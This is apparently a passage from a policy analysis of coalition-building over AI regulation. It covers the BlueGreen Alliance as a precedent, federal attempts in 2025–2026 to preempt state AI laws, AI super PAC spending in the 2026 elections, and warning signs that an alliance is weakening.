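Unions and environmentalists faced a similar problem and built a lasting coalition. In 2006, the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance to campaign for policies that would cut pollution and create good jobs. Other unions and environmental groups joined. Members could support wind power for different reasons, environmentalists to cut pollution and steelworkers for the jobs making steel for turbines.

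Pipelines nearly always divided them. Construction unions expected thousands of jobs from Keystone XL, which would have carried Canadian oil to the United States, while environmental groups treated stopping it as a test of whether the country was serious about the climate. The alliance took no position. But when President Obama rejected the pipeline in January 2012, several of its member unions joined environmental groups in publicly supporting him. The Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers, quit the alliance in anger.

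A similar dispute broke out in 2016 over the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The AFL-CIO supported it, and building-trades leaders attacked the unions that stood with the Standing Rock Sioux, the tribe leading the protests. The BlueGreen Alliance also survived this dispute and later campaigned for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Under that law, most large clean-energy projects received five times the basic tax credit if they paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices. Congress cut back many of the credits in 2025, but the alliance was still operating.

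The BlueGreen Alliance meets the definition of a durable coalition, even though it lost a member. It had permanent staff and years of experience handling disagreements. Staying neutral on the pipeline protected the organization, though it didn't stop members from fighting over the issue elsewhere. Most important, the laws it backed benefited both unions and environmentalists. The same tax credit covered wages and emissions, so it was hard to split off the unions by offering them only the wage provisions.

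Data centers could divide an alliance on AI as pipelines divided unions and environmentalists. A coalition could stay neutral on whether to build them, and ask that any company receiving public subsidies for one use union labor and submit its models to outside tests. Building trades unions would have a reason to defend such a law. Some residents who want no data center would leave the coalition, as the Laborers left theirs over Keystone.

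AI oversight offers workers fewer jobs than clean energy did, because testing models requires very little labor. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight people to carry out its duties under SB 53. AI safety groups will therefore have to offer unions something other than jobs, most obviously help with the workplace bills that these groups have so far left to the unions.

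## Holding together under opposition: federal preemption and the 2026 elections

Unions and AI safety groups seldom lobby for each other's bills, but since 2025 both have repeatedly faced attempts to block state AI laws with a federal rule. This preemption would affect laws that parents, musicians, unions and safety researchers each worked to pass, among others. The fight is the best available test of whether allies with different fears stay together, because supporters of preemption keep trying new approaches.

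| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | What it offered opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium, later cut to five | In the last version, partial exemptions for child safety and artists' voices |
| Defense bill, November 2025 | Similar moratorium | Nothing firm |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and threats to their federal funding | A promise to leave child safety out of the law Trump wants from Congress |
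| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of frontier developers twice a year |

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senators then changed the clause so that states that kept regulating AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, so the clause could have passed without a single Democrat. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, no previous plan to block state laws without replacing them had gotten this far.

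The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, adds consumer groups, unions, civil-rights groups and religious organizations. They wrote separate letters and gave different reasons:

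- Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to make their own laws.
- Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of talking to a chatbot, wrote that companies would get "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".
- The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".
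- Unions and AI safety advocates said that companies wanted to escape accountability.

Concern about extinction played almost no part in the moratorium's defeat. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries mainly about catastrophic risks, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the opposition had essentially nothing to do with them. The national-security frame mostly helped supporters of the moratorium. Republicans who favored the moratorium thought the country needed it to compete with China, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

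### A compromise that lasted about a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's AI laws and had long tried to pass a federal law on children's online safety. On the last weekend of June, Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, offered her a deal in which the moratorium would last five years and states could still enforce laws on child safety and on AI copies of musicians' voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

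Exemptions like these can break up an alliance because each member is defending different laws. Parents want rules for chatbots, musicians want control of their voices, unions want limits on automated firing, and safety researchers want frontier laws such as California's SB 53. If the parents and musicians get their exemptions, they have little reason to keep opposing preemption. The unions and researchers must then oppose it without the allies whom senators find hardest to refuse. Child safety is the most useful exemption for preemption's supporters to offer, since hardly any politician wants to vote against it.

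But under the deal, even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics called the wording vague and expected many lawsuits, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). A company could have argued in court that almost any strict rule for chatbots was such a burden. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, said the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers".

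Blackburn signaled support on Sunday and withdrew it late Monday. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", which suggests that the groups she had hoped to satisfy had told her so. She and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole moratorium, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

That score makes the opposition look much stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so the Democrats needed only four Republican votes to remove the moratorium. After Blackburn left the deal, a reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes counted three likely Republican opponents. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, senators had no reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against removal. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown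 and O'Brien, 2025) reports Cruz's view that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed.

The exemption won over one senator for about a day, and there is no sign it permanently won over any of the groups it was meant to satisfy. That is encouraging for the alliance, but the exemption was easy to refuse because it was badly worded, and Congress has not voted on a better-worded one. Blackburn also didn't object to preemption itself. She said Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, and a bill that combined those with a moratorium might have kept her vote.

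Turning down a separate deal is the greatest sacrifice an ally can make to show commitment, and Blackburn may have suffered for it. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, said her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republicans considered adding a moratorium on state AI regulation to the annual defense bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and said that overregulation by states threatened growth (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). More than 270 state lawmakers objected. UnHerd (2025) described an unusually broad alliance, from progressive Democrats to Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley.

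This time 36 attorneys general signed a joint letter, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), four fewer than in May. Congressional leaders left the moratorium out of the defense bill, so it had now failed twice in six months. Opponents had much less time to organize against the second attempt.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. That exemption applied only to the proposal, so parents had no guarantee that the task force wouldn't sue states over child-safety laws.

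An executive order can't repeal a state law. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said so publicly, and the privacy organization EPIC has made the same argument. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States also kept legislating. New York's governor agreed to sign the RAISE Act that same month, and California passed its second chatbot law in 2026. The order may still have discouraged other states from passing laws, since a small state might not want to pay for a court case against the federal government.

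### Audits in exchange for preemption

The most serious offer came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law.

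In 2025, Cruz tried to win over people who cared about children and musicians. This draft instead offered AI safety groups something they had wanted for years. If those groups had accepted, unions and consumer groups would have had to fight preemption without them.

Unions and consumer advocates objected to a bipartisan draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By July, Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing to block state laws, according to the progressive group Demand Progress. Congress had not passed a law blocking them by early December.

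The alliance against preemption has therefore held together through two wins, an executive order and at least two offers meant to win over some of its members, which makes it durable by the usual standard for a coalition. But its members have so far only had to agree on what they oppose. A union and a safety researcher can both reject a bill while wanting opposite changes to it, and if the bill fails, both keep the existing state laws.

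To pass a federal law, the members of a coalition have to accept the same text. Suppose five groups each have an 80% chance of accepting a given bill, and decide independently. The chance that all five accept it is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Compromise can improve those odds, but each concession to one group may lose the support of another, and nobody has yet produced a federal bill that unions, children's groups and AI safety groups all support.

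### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption have a good argument about who should regulate frontier AI. A company trains one model and offers it in every state, so California's rules affect people in Ohio who have no vote in California. Sam Altman told Cruz's committee that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules. Small companies would find it harder still. At a hypothetical $100,000 per state, the legal work for all 50 would cost $5 million, which would barely affect OpenAI but might bankrupt a startup.

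The federal government also has weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, which states lack. Congress already sets national rules for aircraft safety, and few people want each state to certify its own airliners. Someone who fears losing control of AI might also prefer federal law because a strong one would cover developers in states that would never act. And if delay helps China, leaving regulation to 50 states is worse than leaving it to Congress, because each state could add its own delay.

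R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote* quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, on a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". Most were bills that states had not passed, but even a tenth as many laws would be a lot for a small company to follow. The public partly agrees that the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI, with 52% favoring this in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey.

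All of this supports a federal law, but the 2025 moratorium didn't include one. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said it offered "nothing in return at the federal level". People can also want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop the states. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for barring states from regulating AI peaked at 20% among Republicans. On frontier models, the patchwork of state laws is smaller than the total suggests, because New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act partly to match California's law.

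Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. That would protect people in states with no AI law, but companies would still face different rules in different states. The dispute is therefore over whether federal law should be a minimum or a maximum. A weak maximum would leave people in California with less protection than they have now, while a strong one might be worth losing some state laws.

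### What the super PACs advertised

The companies' supporters also tried to change who sits in Congress. Two rival networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, though it says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have given it $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). A sister group, Build American AI, ran issue ads for federal rules in place of state ones.

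Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic and has passed about $24 million to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But if that money pays for lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on advertisements, and it doesn't have to reveal who those donors are.

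Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. One group that Leading the Future funds praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees similarly backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with advertisements that seemed to support Trump in one case and criticize him in the other. Public First Action had told Axios in February that it wanted to make AI policy a standard campaign topic, but that is hard to do with advertisements about other subjects.

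The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a cosponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their primary spending. According to the training company AI CERTs, Leading the Future's side attacked Bores over the immigration contracts of his former employer, Palantir. Bores said he had quit because of that work. The network evidently thought Democrats would respond better to a message about immigration enforcement than to one against regulating AI, although some of its ads also said his bill would kill jobs.

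Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted oversight. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). His defeat could still discourage other legislators, who may notice the millions of dollars of attacks that a frontier bill brought more than the reasons he lost. Public First's money reduces that risk, because legislators who expect help have less to fear from such attacks.

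In October, the advocacy group Guardrails Action also threatened candidates, warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Politicians will believe such a threat only if the group can show that it can sway votes, and neither industry network showed that it could that autumn.

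### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The table shows results from the most informative races involving AI money. The sums come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
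| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
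| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

Stan and White differ on the South Carolina total, which White puts at nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

The results were bad for Leading the Future, but they don't show that voters chose oversight. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including those the safety side supported, as one would expect when Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Prices, the war with Iran and corruption also hurt Republicans. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so few close races tested its spending. It still has just over $20 million.

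Local votes are better evidence of what people think about AI, or at least about its buildings. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new ones. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Husted was also the Republican sponsor of a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm in children, so anger at data centers may have helped remove an ally of the child-safety groups. (Crypto companies had spent more than $64 million on Husted's side, so Brown's victory was hardly a verdict on AI alone.)

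The new majority makes a moratorium with no federal standard unlikely in the next Congress, and a frontier bill looks more likely. The journalist Shakeel Hashim predicted that one would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Casey Newton, whose column that article summarizes, is less confident, because Congress talked for years about regulating social media and never passed anything meaningful. Industry lobbyists would probably demand preemption in any deal, and the allies would then have to decide what to accept in return.

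### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Fear of extinction from AI has become more partisan since 2023 because it has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's figures are the clearest evidence of a growing divide because the pollster repeated the same question.

There is less evidence of a growing divide over policy. The gap between the parties was about as wide in AP-NORC's September poll as in Annenberg's in early 2026, but the pollsters asked different questions. The AI Policy Institute's June poll found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

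In the Annenberg survey, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same way Trump did. Only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said the same about immigration. If Annenberg repeats the question in 2027 and the AI shares have fallen, AI will have become a more ordinary partisan issue.

Politicians may turn AI oversight into a partisan issue. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters more often adopt the positions of politicians they already like than choose politicians for their positions. Democrats have now won an election in which many of them attacked data centers, while a Republican president has promoted the industry. By July, Leading the Future's committees had spent $8 million against Democrats, most of it in one primary, and nothing against Republicans, according to the tracker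 Citation Needed. If Republican voters start to see AI oversight as a Democratic cause, their narrow majorities in favor of it could disappear even if no one makes a new argument about AI.

Republican officials haven't left the issue, however. The Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia joined the October 2026 suits against OpenAI. None of those states is on the list of signers that the Tennessee Attorney General published in May 2025. Their attorneys general may have disliked the moratorium too, but they didn't join the public fight against it. Child safety can evidently bring in Republicans who didn't join a broader campaign for state AI laws.

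### Signs that an alliance is weakening

Outsiders can watch for several signs before an alliance breaks up:

- Names disappear between one joint letter and the next. The fall from 40 attorneys general to 36 might only reflect a short deadline, but it would be more worrying if everyone who left belonged to the same party.
- A member stops opposing the whole bill and starts asking for its own exemption.
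- Members hear about a partner's negotiations from the news, as California's children's groups did when Common Sense Media made its deal with OpenAI.
- Partners stay silent when someone offers one of them a deal. In 2025, opponents attacked the child-safety exemption within two days.
- One donor pays for most of the work. Public First's allies should ask what it would do about a federal bill that Anthropic liked and unions opposed.
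- New endorsements come from only one party.
- Each member can say which bill it would block, but they can't name one that all of them would support.
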